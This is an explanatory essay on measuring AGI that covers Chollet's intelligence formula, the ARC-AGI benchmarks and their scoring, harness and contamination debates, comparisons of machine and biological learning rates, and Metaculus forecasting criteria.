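Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 400 of those bits, perhaps because they know what a board and a turn are. Practice games contain the other 600. Even combined with the learners' initial knowledge, the simplest program that plays the practice games perfectly lacks 400 bits that new positions require, so *GD* is 0.4 for both.

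The fast learner absorbs all 600 bits in its first pass through the games. The slow learner absorbs 200 bits per pass, so it needs three passes through the same games. It encounters 600 bits it has not yet absorbed in the first pass, 400 in the second and 200 in the third, which makes 1,200 bits of experience. Both learners then play equally well.

The table adds a third player, and its developer built 900 bits of strategy into that player. To keep the arithmetic simple, *ω* and *θ* are 1 and every player is certain to succeed.

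| Player | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25 |
| Pre-programmed player | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05 |

The pre-programmed player has the same total of priors and experience as the fast learner, but it scores far less because its developer left it so little to work out. With all 1,000 bits built in, it would score zero. Knowing chess does not make a grandmaster less intelligent, but the grandmaster would have to be tested on something else.

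No algorithm can compute H in general, so nobody can put exact numbers into the formula for a real system. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical commentary, makes the broader objection that its author has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, and in practice recommends a simpler comparison between two systems. The tester chooses tasks that both can learn, makes sure that they start with similar priors, fixes a level of skill, and sees which system needs less experience to reach it. This compares amounts of information, though Chollet mentions time and energy as alternatives.

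### The first ARC test

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each item shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, choosing the size of the output grid and filling it in. In one item, the answer is the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line rebounds when it hits an obstacle. Every cell must be right, and the test-taker gets three attempts.

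Each item has its own rule, so its few examples are meant to be the only relevant experience available. The test also lists the priors it assumes. They come from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth:

- objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact
- some things pursue goals
- one can count, compare and add small numbers
- shapes have simple geometric properties, such as symmetry and being inside or outside something

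The items avoid language, pictures of real things and learned symbols such as arrows.

Two small systems get their skill at these puzzles from different sources. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for rules using hand-built detectors for core knowledge, so its skill depends heavily on priors. It solved 13.33% of the public items in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, for $0.000035 each. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde instead trained a small neural network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles for an hour and a half. By Chollet's measure, a model that needed millions of similar puzzles to reach the same 44% would be a much less efficient learner.

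ARC's priors are human ones, so the test favours minds like ours. Chollet accepts this and argues that any test has to favour something, because no method of learning works well on every conceivable problem. People are specialised too, since they are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. A test of general intelligence therefore needs a scope, and the tasks that matter to people are the only scope we know how to assess. This is a fair defence of ARC as a test of human-like intelligence, but a machine with quite different priors could do badly on it and still be an excellent learner elsewhere.

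In the first check on humans, at least one of three people with high IQs solved each item. This shows that the items are solvable, but it is weak evidence of how typical adults would perform.

### Why there are three versions

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. In 2020, the winning competition entry solved about 20% of the hidden items by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, one entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a system adjusts its weights during the test. Scores then rose quickly with models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

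In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that in many items each step depends on the result of the one before, so a solver can't guess the outcome without carrying out the steps. People took about 300 seconds per item on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. This time the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people.

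The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Large commercial models score even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation believes that training for the format helped produce such scores. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The hidden test puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that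 the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player also has to discover the goal. Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

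The designers also checked games for novelty with a practical test that loosely resembles Chollet's formula. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. To discourage training on the public examples, the foundation published only 25 fairly easy games. It keeps another 110 harder ones, with different mechanics, for testing.

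### Counting actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level of a game it has never seen. An action is anything the player submits that affects the game. Thinking, running code and using other tools do not count. Restarting a level counts as one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), and the actions from the failed attempt still count.

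The foundation got the human figures by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten completed.

For each level, the baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who finished it. If five people finish, that is the third best. A system that takes *a* actions then scores

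min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

for the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The game score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, a system that matches the baseline on five levels and never finishes the sixth gets 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all games.

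This baseline is higher than "human-level" suggests. People who fail a level are not counted, so if five of ten finish, the baseline is set by the third-best player, who outperformed seven of the ten. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game. A typical person playing all of them would fail some and score below 100%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but an action count includes both the moves used to learn the rules and the moves needed to complete the level. If a level takes 40 moves even for someone who knows the rules, a person who finishes in 50 has used 10 to learn, and a system that finishes in 60 has used 20. The system needed twice as many moves to learn, yet it scores (50/60)², or 69%. The foundation estimates the fewest moves needed to complete a game once the player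 understands it, so it could subtract that number and report the moves used for learning separately. The result would still partly reflect planning ability, since a good planner may waste fewer moves after learning the rules.

The visual format may also affect the comparison. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, with short strings in place of the grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people were no longer more efficient. The text versions were not exact copies, because some puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the official ones. Still, the result suggests that some of the early gap between people and models came from differences in seeing the grids and reasoning about space rather than in learning.

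The foundation had argued that perception was not the limiting factor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it received better supporting software, although the game presented its grids in the same way. But that software let the model analyse past frames with code, which may have helped it read them.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness.

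The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. Scores are much higher with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines the results that ARC Prize and Faisal report.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
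| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation planned to publish official scores without any special harness, arguing that a real AGI would not need outside help with a new task. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The foundation now publishes both results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

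The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't have to forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same software. With the adapter, reasoning length matters surprisingly little. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none".

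ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. A system can fall slightly short on the remaining levels and still get nearly full marks, because the scoring formula gives extra credit, up to a limit, for beating the baseline on other levels of the same game.

Astra used actions efficiently, but it cost more than ten times as much per game as a person. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test. The foundation's human testers got through about nine games per session, so each game cost it at most about $21 in pay. Astra's standard run cost $26,098. TNW reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, on games that Astra solved with both harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the relationship between cost and performance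 a key measure of efficiency, but the score does not include cost.

### Training for the format

Developers can also prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

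*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and kept notes on what they had confirmed. The developers also trained some of the weights with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, though not on the test games. Smaller general-purpose models on ARC Prize's own list, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly score below 6%. The conditions differ, but the gap suggests that preparing for the format can raise scores by tens of percentage points.

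The foundation tries to keep such preparation out of its official results. It never reports scores on the public games, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. It tests models on hidden games, without software designed for ARC. In early trials, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, a model scored the 97.1% mentioned above, but the same model scored 0% on another game. The foundation also expects the most general ideas from harnesses to become part of ordinary models, and they would then count in the official results.

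These rules control the software during the test, but not what a company did in training. A company could train a model on millions of invented games and offer it as a general-purpose product, and the foundation might have no way to tell. In terms of Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures something like the experience *E* that a system needs within a game, but not its priors *P*.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like ARC should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. This restriction arguably applies to current language models, whose training gives them an enormous amount of information about video games. However, the formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task as a prior, so most of a model's training data hardly matters. The human testers were also adults, many of whom had presumably played video games. The comparison between Astra and people is still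 informative, but nobody has measured the prior experience on either side.

### How much a puzzle score shows

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire. Its games involve no language and no other people. They are over in 20 minutes, so they don't test whether a system can keep improving for years, as a person learning Finnish or the violin has to.

A system may also solve a test item without gaining the skill that the item was supposed to measure. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether a system that solves an ARC-AGI-1 item has learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related cases.

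Chollet's own standard is that researchers should establish what a benchmark predicts by comparing success on the test with success at real tasks. The foundation points out that ARC-AGI-1 registered the arrival of reasoning models, which then proved very useful for programming. This supports the test, but it is a single case that the foundation identified afterwards. Astra's results are less encouraging. Its standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet TNW reports that the two models tied on a broad index of capabilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These results don't contradict each other, because the index mostly measures skill, but they do mean that one can't infer a general leap from the ARC score.

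The foundation did not declare AGI when Astra passed the human baseline. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is consistent with the foundation's definition, which requires efficient learning of any human skill, since the games test only one kind of skill. Passing ARC-AGI-3 was therefore never sufficient for AGI, and the foundation has not said what result would be. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. The next one, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

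## Learning as fast as a biological brain

Chollet's formula measures learning against information, and ARC-AGI-3 measures it against actions in a game. A definition could instead compare machines with living things directly, by requiring an AGI to learn "at a biologically comparable rate". That wording is hypothetical, but real definitions can be almost as open to interpretation. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition allows a system no more resources than a person would use, and people could disagree about which resources count.

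A rate of learning needs units, just as speed is measured in units such as kilometres per hour. The phrase "biologically comparable" doesn't specify those units, which organism to compare with, or when the learning starts.

### Six ways to measure a rate of learning

Suppose a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in 40 hours of lessons spread over four months. One can measure this in at least six ways:

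- *Examples needed* are the 40 hours at the wheel. A learner that needs few examples has high *sample efficiency*.
- *Clock time* is the four months from the first lesson to the driving test.
- *Lifetime experience* is all 17 years, in which the teenager watched traffic, rode a bicycle and learned to read road signs.
- *Sensory data* is the number of bits that reached the teenager's eyes and ears, either in the lessons or since birth.
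- *Energy* for the lessons is about 0.8 kilowatt-hours, since a brain runs on roughly 20 watts. One could count computation instead.
- *Retention* is whether the teenager can still drive after a winter without practice, and whether learning to drive has spoiled their cycling.

Suppose a program learns to drive as well as the teenager in a weekend, by practising for a million simulated hours on many computers at once. It learned about 60 times faster than the teenager by clock time, but 25,000 times slower by hours of practice.

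The time a system takes to process one input is separate from the time it takes to learn. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) introduces AGITB, a benchmark in which a system has to learn to predict sequences of signals. The benchmark limits the clock time that the system may take over each input. But it measures learning time in inputs rather than seconds, and sets no general limit on how many the system may need. It also does not require the system to remember a sequence after predicting it correctly once.

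Biology has no single learning speed that could serve as the standard. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), animals get used to a sensation in seconds, adapt a movement over hours and learn over a lifetime of years, while evolution works over millennia. Language models have only two time scales, pretraining and use.

### Which brain, and starting from when

A machine that learned as fast as a fruit fly would technically meet this standard, because a fruit fly has a biological brain. Even within one species, learning speed depends on what is being learned. Rats can learn to avoid a new flavour after it has made them ill once, but they struggle to link the illness to a light or a sound. Presumably they evolved to link illness to flavours but not to lights or sounds.

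There are at least three points from which to start counting human learning. Starting at birth compares a newborn with a network whose weights are still random, while starting in adulthood compares an adult with a model that has finished pretraining. Starting at the origin of life includes evolution as part of human learning.

Researchers disagree about what a newborn starts with. AGITB requires a system to start without knowledge of its environment, and Šprogar assumes that brains do the same. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says nearly the opposite, that people are "intelligent from the start" at simple things and build on that. If Tenenbaum is right, a network with random weights starts with much less than a baby does.

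Unfair comparisons of learning speed usually measure the two learners from different starting points. People often count every word of a language model's pretraining, but count only the ten minutes an adult spends learning a card game and leave out everything the adult learned before.

### Two hours of Atari

Researchers can measure learning speed unusually exactly on Atari's console games from the 1970s and 1980s, because they have trained agents on these games for over a decade and count every frame. The agents use reinforcement learning, which here means that they see the screen, try actions and learn from the score.

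In 2015, DeepMind's agent DQN trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives the equivalent as 38.5 days of non-stop play and adds that some later agents used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years.

Researchers usually report scores relative to a person:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

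In Breakout, for example, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent that earns 23.3 points scores 75%. The human reference comes from a professional games tester in the DQN study. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses that study's figures, so "human-level" in this field often means the level one professional tester reached more than ten years ago.

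The tester had about two hours to practise each game. A later benchmark, Atari 100K, gives agents about the same time on each of 26 games: 100,000 actions of four frames each, or 111 minutes of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on it. EfficientZero's median score across the games was 109%, compared with 96% for DQN, which had 500 times as much play.

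Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Bigger, Better, Faster* with an agent called BBF, which needed much less computation. If the requirement is to match a person's skill after the same amount of play, EfficientZero and BBF met it years ago on a typical game.

These results don't show that agents such as BBF learn as efficiently as people. BBF's headline score averages only the middle half of its results, and Schwarzer and colleagues noted that no agent had reached the human level on all 26 games without using far more data. The benchmark also compares skill only after a fixed amount of practice, so it doesn't show who learned faster along the way. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) cites a study in which people learned to play such games acceptably within minutes.

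The budget also covers only real play, so "two hours of experience" can include far more than two hours of practice. BBF stores its experience and does eight rounds of learning from it for every action it takes, or about 800,000 in total. Other agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and practise inside it. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compares this to human imagination and treats it as using no real-world experience. That is reasonable if real play is the scarce resource, as it is for a robot that can break.

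The agents' case is stronger when prior knowledge is taken into account, however. BBF begins with random weights and no knowledge of balls, ladders or keys, while the tester was an adult who knew about all three. Counting from birth, BBF learns much faster than a human, since no baby can play Breakout after two hours awake. Part of this advantage comes from the years researchers had spent refining such agents on these same games. BBF's design choices also helped on 29 games outside the benchmark, so the refinement didn't only fit the agents to the benchmark's 26 games.

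Broad experience does not adequately replace practice on Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared general models that handle images and text with agents trained on each game. The specialised agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games in 30-second tests.

### The same learners by the clock and the electricity meter

BBF takes about ten hours on half of an A100, a powerful graphics processor, to learn from less than two hours of play. On a typical game, it therefore matches the tester in how much play it needs to learn, but takes about five times as long. EfficientZero trains in 8.5 hours but needs four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores. These times depend on the hardware as well as the agent.

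DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, trained within days by playing many games at the same time. Ye and colleagues report that it played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional about 11,500 years at five games a day.

By a rough calculation, BBF uses some 50 times as much energy as the tester's brain, even ignoring the rest of the computer. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, so running half of one for ten hours takes around 2 kilowatt-hours. The tester's brain uses about 0.04 kilowatt-hours in two hours.

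### The words a child hears

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models read. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child whom adults rarely talk to may hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads a great deal might have taken in 400 million words. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, or somewhat fewer words, and DeepMind's Chinchilla on about a trillion. The models therefore got between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people get.

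Other estimates for children differ, but by much less than this gap. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year.

These figures show how much text developers used, which may be more than their models needed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows a small model whose accuracy on a grammar test rose from chance to 74% over about 300 billion tokens. But the model's designers never tried to teach it grammar from as little text as possible, so 300 billion is a poor estimate of the minimum it needed.

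The BabyLM Challenge tests the minimum more directly. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, a rounded-up estimate of what a child has heard by age 12. The results depend on which part of language is tested. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but they made slower progress on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that even the most impressive BabyLM entries could not produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

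BabyLM has the same loophole as Atari 100K. It limited the size of the text but not how many times a model could read it. A model that reads 100 million words 20 times gets two billion words of exposure from 100 million words of examples. Text written by a model trained only on the permitted words didn't count towards the limit either. Children also practise by themselves, and *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* argues that researchers overlook this *endogenous* input, the language that learners produce themselves. A requirement about examples therefore has to state whether repetition and self-generated language count.

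### A rate that changes with age

"The rate at which a child learns words" is not one number. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

*t*^*κ*,

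where *t* is the child's age and *κ* (kappa) measures acceleration. If *κ* is 1, every hour of listening is worth the same, and twice the experience gives twice the odds. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even with a *κ* of 10, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

This fits everyday experience. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the models' *κ* stayed around 1.

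It is less certain why children learn words faster as they get older than that they do. Older children have better memories, process speech faster and use words they know to work out new ones. The data are parents' reports of what children say, so better pronunciation could also contribute. Frank's models were versions of GPT-2, a design from 2019, and a large current model can pick up an invented word from one sentence in a prompt. But a definition that requires learning "as fast as a child" still has to give the child's age, because a system could match a one-year-old's rate and fall far behind a three-year-old's.

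According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. This figure is a count of words converted to years. At 2 to 7 million words a year, 92,000 years is 184 to 644 billion words, about the size of GPT-3's training text. In elapsed time, a language model learns language faster than a child does, because developers pretrain it in months.

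### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, used a similar comparison in 2024 to reach the opposite result. LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves together carry about 20 megabytes a second. The child has then received

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has had over 50 times as much data as the model. But the model was trained on around 7.5 trillion words and the child has heard about 19 million, so by word count the model has had about 400,000 times as much data as the child.

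LeCun's calculation is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that children learn from almost nothing, but the factor of 50 is uncertain because it assumes that each of the two million nerve fibres carries ten bytes a second. At one byte a second, the factor falls to about six. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from second to second, whereas text is a compact summary of what people found worth writing down. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so most of those bytes can't be necessary for language or general intelligence.

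Vision could still explain part of the gap between the number of words children need and the number language models need. Frank lists it as one of three possible explanations, along with what evolution built in and the social, interactive way adults talk to children. A child who hears "ball" while looking at one learns more from the word than a model that has only the surrounding text.

### Keeping what one has learned

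A system that learns quickly can also forget quickly. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep learning new skills without losing old ones.

BBF works around the problem. After every 40,000 rounds of learning, it resets the last layers of its network completely and moves the earlier ones halfway back to random values. It then relearns from stored recordings of its play. The resets help because such networks otherwise stay too strongly shaped by their earliest experience. However, the method depends on keeping the recordings. BBF also trains a new network for every game, while the human tester used the same brain for all of them.

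*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that scored 110.4% on Atari 100K. Using one model for all the games is closer to what people do, although the model trained on them in parallel. A person usually learns one game, then another, and can return to the first.

*Creating Intelligence* (2026) names continuous learning and energy efficiency as the two traits that evolution optimised and current AI lacks. Retention needs its own test because a language model may learn a new card game from a prompt containing the rules and two sample hands, as quickly as any adult, but lose that ability when the conversation ends.

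The table compares three cases of learning with a human counterpart. "Passes" means the system needs no more than the person does to learn the skill, or keeps the skill as well as the person does.

| Measure | BBF learns an Atari game (compared with the tester) | A language model learns English in pretraining (compared with a child) | The same model learns a card game from the prompt (compared with an adult) |
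|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Passes on a typical game | Fails | Can pass |
| Clock time | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lifetime experience | Passes, as it starts with none | Fails by words | Fails by words |
| Sensory data since birth | Passes | Passes by LeCun's count | Passes by LeCun's count |
| Energy | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether pretraining counts |
| Retention | Untested from one game to the next | Passes while the weights stay fixed | Fails unless something stores the lesson |

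Each of the three passes by at least one measure, but not by all of them. A company could choose a measure after seeing the results and truthfully announce "biologically comparable learning", and a critic could truthfully deny it by citing another measure.

### Does evolution count as training?

One argument for counting evolution as part of a brain's learning is that some animals hardly need to learn. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider can spin a web without being taught. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much of animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, rather than from learning after birth. On this view, pretraining a network resembles evolution and childhood combined, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

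*Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) uses an invented example to show how much a head start can matter. An agent that begins with 400 million bits of suitable knowledge learns a set of goals in 25 years. Evolution starting from nothing needs 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of agents' lives, or 170 million years of elapsed time if a billion agents are alive at once. The exact numbers matter little, but the example shows that anyone who counts evolution as part of learning must also choose whether to measure elapsed time or the combined experience of every ancestor and failed competitor.

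The main objection is that a genome is small. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A language model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. The genome is also far too small to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Zador made this point himself and concluded that genes carry compact rules for building a brain. Such rules may well include a tendency to notice faces or a sense that objects persist, but they can't include facts such as the capital of France, which a language model learns in pretraining.

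Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, raised another objection in a November 2025 interview. Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared us for them. Since people also learn these efficiently, Sutskever suspects that they have a better general way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. This is plausible, though evolution would also have produced that general way of learning.

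Whether to count evolution as part of human learning depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know why brains learn from so little data has to count it, because it may be most of the reason. Someone asking whether a system can learn a new job as quickly as a person does, however, can ignore both the person's evolution and childhood and the model's pretraining. It would be inconsistent to count the past of one but not the other.

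### Does learning speed belong in the definition?

Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, which people can't do with what they have learned. Gubrud saw this as an advantage of machines in 1997. If one copy spends the equivalent of 92,000 years learning a language, a billion users can benefit the next day. On this argument, slow learning only makes a system more expensive to produce so, like the price of chips, it doesn't belong in a definition of AGI.

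The argument works when there are plenty of examples. Suppose an insurer introduces a new kind of claim, which a person can learn to process from 50 worked examples and a model from 20,000. If 1,000 clerks study 50 examples each, they study 50,000 in total. The model is trained on 20,000 once and its copies need no further training, so it needs less training overall.

But the clerks can all study the same 50 examples, while the model needs 20,000 different ones. If only 300 such claims exist, that is enough to train the clerks but not the model. Copying a trained model spreads the effort of learning over many users, but it doesn't create the missing examples. Examples are also scarce for a new disease with 40 known patients, or for one client's unusual habits. A definition that aims to cover all the cognitive work people do has to include such cases, so it needs to require some ability to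 learn from few examples.

Sutskever goes further and makes learning central. In the same interview, he said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He described the system he has in mind as like a very bright, eager 15-year-old who could learn any job, rather than one that can already do them all. In 2026, LeCun and co-authors likewise proposed focusing on how fast a system adapts to new tasks and giving up generality as the goal.

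A system that already does every existing job well would transform the economy, however slowly it had learned, so definitions based on economic substitution can do without a learning requirement. But Chollet's point about changing work still applies, because developers would have to keep retraining such a system as jobs changed, and how fast they could do it would matter.

Sample efficiency and retention belong most clearly in a definition based on human abilities, because a system that lacks them cannot do certain things at all. Clock time matters when there are deadlines. Energy use affects a system's cost, and evaluators can report it separately, as DeepMind proposes for response speed.

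### Turning the phrase into a test

The hypothetical requirement was that *an AGI must learn at a biologically comparable rate*. Three revisions can make it testable.

The first revision chooses a unit, an organism and a starting point:

*An AGI must learn an unfamiliar game from no more rounds of practice than an adult human needs.*

This wording excludes an agent like DQN if it needs 926 hours of play where people need two. It also means that learning as fast as a fly is not enough. It no longer counts energy or past experience, so a system with an enormous amount of pretraining can pass. Nobody can run the test yet, because it does not specify which games to use, which adults to compare against or what level of skill to require.

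The second revision supplies them:

*Evaluators write ten new games and keep them private. The system and 300 representative adults get the same instructions and 20 practice rounds of each game, followed by ten scored rounds, all within one day per game. The system's average percentile over the ten games must be at least 50, and it must reach the 10th percentile on every game.*

Keeping the games private excludes a system that already knows them from training. The average excludes a system that does well on two games and poorly on the rest, and the minimum excludes one that is hopeless at any of them. Neither standard requires the system to beat the median adult on every game, which most adults couldn't do. The one-day limit allows a system to rehearse in a world model, but not for weeks. With 300 adults, the sampling error near the median is about three percentile points on each game, so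 a score of 49 is not clearly different from 51.

A system could still pass by learning each game from the prompt and then losing it, or by training a separate network for each one. The third revision adds retention:

*The system learns the ten games one after another, and its developers may not intervene. A week after the last game, evaluators retest the system and the same adults on all ten without further practice. The system may use anything that it stored by itself, and it must meet both standards again.*

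This excludes a system that overwrites what it learned about the first game while it learns the tenth, and one that needs an engineer to load the right network. The evaluators should also give the system a few scored rounds before it practises. Otherwise, a model that plays well from the instructions alone would pass the retest without learning or remembering anything. An assistant that keeps good notes on each game could pass fairly, even if its weights never change.

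## AGI in forecasting questions and expert surveys

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be scored only if someone has specified beforehand which conditions count as arrival. Forecasters call these conditions *resolution criteria*. People stake points, money or their reputations on them years in advance, so who was right can depend on how one vague word is interpreted, and editing the criteria can change what earlier forecasters were predicting.

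Metaculus, a website where members of the public publish probability forecasts, runs the two best-known forecasting questions about AGI. In one, users forecast when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and in the other, the first "general" one. Each question requires a single system to meet four criteria.

### The weakly general AI question

Metaculus describes the four criteria of the weaker question as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

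- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous word like "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college-entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
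- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

An earlier wording presented this list as a definition of "artificial general intelligence", but the later wording uses only the term "AI system". The human standard is odd because three-quarters of the students who take the SAT do not meet the third criterion.

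In February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four requirements as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game, but this count is too generous.

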